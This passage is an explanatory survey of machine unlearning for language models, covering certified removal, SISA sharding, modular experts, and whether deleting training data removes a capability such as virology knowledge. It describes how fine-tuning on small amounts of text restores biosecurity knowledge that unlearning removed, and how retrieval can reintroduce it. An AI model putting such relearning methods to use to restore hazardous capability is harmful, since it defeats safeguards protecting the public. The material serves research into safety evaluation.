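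The facts that support a family relation are easy to list because family relations follow a few known rules. But a step in a laboratory protocol might follow from ordinary chemistry in ways nobody has written down, and a developer could not delete ordinary chemistry without ruining the model for legitimate users. It is unclear how often a current model could reconstruct a hazardous method this way, but better reasoning should make it easier. Roland and colleagues' larger models did better in absolute terms than their smaller ones on the subjects removed from them, though reconstruction is only one possible reason.

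### Certified removal

Some methods come with a mathematical proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require an edited model to be almost indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted example. They express this as a ratio of probabilities:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The condition must hold for every set T of possible models, every training set and every deleted example. ε sets how strict the guarantee is. With ε = 0.1, the ratio must stay between 0.90 and 1.11, and with ε = 0 the two distributions are identical.

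Edited weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal what was deleted. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each weight depends on a single training example and would be zero without it. If the edit leaves one of these weights at 0.01, the model behaves almost as if the example had never been in the training data, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that it was.

Their method makes one calculated change to the weights:

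new w = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. Suppose the model is a single number, w, trained to minimize half the sum of its squared distances from 2, 4 and 9. The best w is their average, 5. To delete the 9, the developer uses Δ = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, because two values remain. The new w is 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4, which is exactly what retraining would give.

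With other losses, the step leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. Errors accumulate with each deletion, and once they exceed what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain. When the developer deletes many examples in one batch, the upper bound on the error grows roughly with the square of their number, so it is about a million times higher for 1,000 examples than for one.

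In a test on photographs of scenes, the method supported over 10,000 deletions before retraining, each of which took about half a second instead of two minutes. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee was also fairly loose, since an ε of 1 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 2.7.

The proof covers only linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, and only loss functions with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Guo and colleagues could apply the method to the last layer of a deep network if the earlier layers had trained on public data that nobody would ask to delete. This helps little with virology, which a language model learns from public text and stores throughout its layers. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites later work on certified unlearning for deep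 networks, so the restriction to linear models may not be permanent.

### Exact deletion by separate training

A developer can avoid approximation by keeping the influence of different data apart from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Split the training data into separate groups, called shards, and divide each shard into slices.
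2. Train one model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition.
3. To answer a question, combine the answers of all the models.
4. To delete an example, find the one model that trained on it, return to the weights saved before its slice was added, and retrain from there without it.

If there are ten shards and the example is in the last slice of one of them, the developer repeats only the final stage of training for one of the ten models. The result is exact because no information passed between that model and the other nine. But as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes, retraining takes a lot of computation when deletion requests affect several shards. Deleting virology papers spread at random over the training data would affect all ten.

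Sorting the data by subject solves that problem. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) added a small expert to a pretrained language model for each of 50 Reddit communities. Text from one community could change only that community's expert. The system answered each user by combining a few of the experts that the user had permission to use.

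The guarantee applies to any two training sets that contain the same text from the permitted communities, however much they differ in text from the others. The system must give the same output probabilities whichever set it was trained on. The part that chooses which experts to use must also meet this condition, because a choice based on forbidden text would reveal something about that text. Removing an expert therefore removes all influence of its community's text without retraining. The guarantee does not cover anything the model learned before the experts were added, because the experts share one pretrained model.

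### Why deleting the data may not delete the capability

Tiwari and colleagues also tested the system on text from communities whose own expert was unavailable. With enough other experts to choose from, it did almost as well as with the matching expert. Its largest improvement over the pretrained model was 8% lower for Reddit text and 4% lower for Python code. The guarantee held, since none of the forbidden text affected the output, but the system could still predict text of that kind.

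Reddit communities have a lot in common, and other experts would probably make up for a missing virology expert less well. Still, a guarantee about data supports a conclusion about a capability only with a further premise:

1. The edited model is indistinguishable from one trained without these documents.
2. A model trained without these documents lacks the capability.
3. Therefore, the edited model lacks the capability.

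Certified removal and SISA establish the first premise. The second depends on what a model can learn from the rest of the data, so no proof about the editing method can show whether it holds.

The second premise can easily be false. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained a few words of French, and the model learned basic French. A developer who had removed every French document would have left those phrases in the training data.

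A guarantee that covers each example separately is weaker still. Guo and colleagues point out that a model can meet their definition of removal without being edited if its developer trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. Such a model can still learn whatever thousands of examples have in common. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that any one virology paper had been removed without reducing the model's knowledge of virology.

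The guarantees remain useful to a person who wants a company to erase their photograph, because the photograph is a known training example and the person may not care whether the model can still recognise faces. But someone worried about biological weapons cares about what the model can do, regardless of which documents taught it.

### Published and hosted models

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) adapted the calculation used in certified removal to large language models in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, searches for the weight change that most reduces the model's ability to predict the forget data for a given change in its outputs on retain data. The proof behind certified removal does not carry over to neural networks, and they claim no formal guarantee. K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU lowered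 it about as much but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions more.

They then fine-tuned models edited with K-FADE, RMU and a third method for 200 steps. Training on a small part of the forget data restored nearly all the lost accuracy for all three methods. K-FADE held up better than the others when they trained on Wikipedia text, but not when they used harmless biology papers. They conclude that none of the methods they tested is robust to fine-tuning.

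A developer who still controls the weights can respond by applying the edit again:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Suppose unlearning lowered one weight from 0.50 to 0.42, and a customer's fine-tuning then raised it to 0.55. The developer adds the same change of −0.08 again and gets 0.47. Reapplying the change takes much less compute than unlearning the fine-tuned model from scratch. It lowered WMDP accuracy again even in models trained directly on the forget data, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other two methods. But it recovered only part of the original effect, so the developer would need to test each repaired model before deploying it.

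Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't repair every copy, because an attacker who has fine-tuned one has no reason to apply the repair. A provider that hosts its model has some control over the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without hazardous biology and connect it to a database of such material only for trusted users. Those users would then benefit from the model's ability to use what it reads. But someone who connected the same database to a published model would restore much of what the developer had filtered out.

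### What a developer can claim

A developer who publishes a model cannot truthfully promise that nobody will bring a capability back. They can report what it cost to do so in a particular test:

relative relearning cost = data the edited model needed / data the reference model needed

Both models have to reach the same score on the same questions, and the attacker should use the best settings found for each. A result below 1 means the edited weights made the attacker's task easier. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the result relative to strict filtering was 0.14 for RMU and 1 for SGTM. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the result relative to document filtering was about 20.

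Reports of this ratio should include the absolute figures. Glarou and Jaggi could accurately say that their method made relearning take 20 times as much data, but an attacker would still need only about 2 million tokens of medical papers, which are easy to find.

For some subjects, suitable text may be an attacker's main expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, and note that the WMDP questions and papers together cost over $200,000 to produce. A collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They do not know how much of that effort an attacker could avoid by using a smaller or poorer collection, so developers should state which data they used to test their claims.

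The measured effort is also only an upper limit on what the easiest attack would require, so the claim should list the attacks tested, including the range of learning rates and whether the attacker could add documents to the prompt. When someone finds an easier attack, the developer of a hosted model can revise both the claim and the model, but a developer who has published the weights can revise only the claim.
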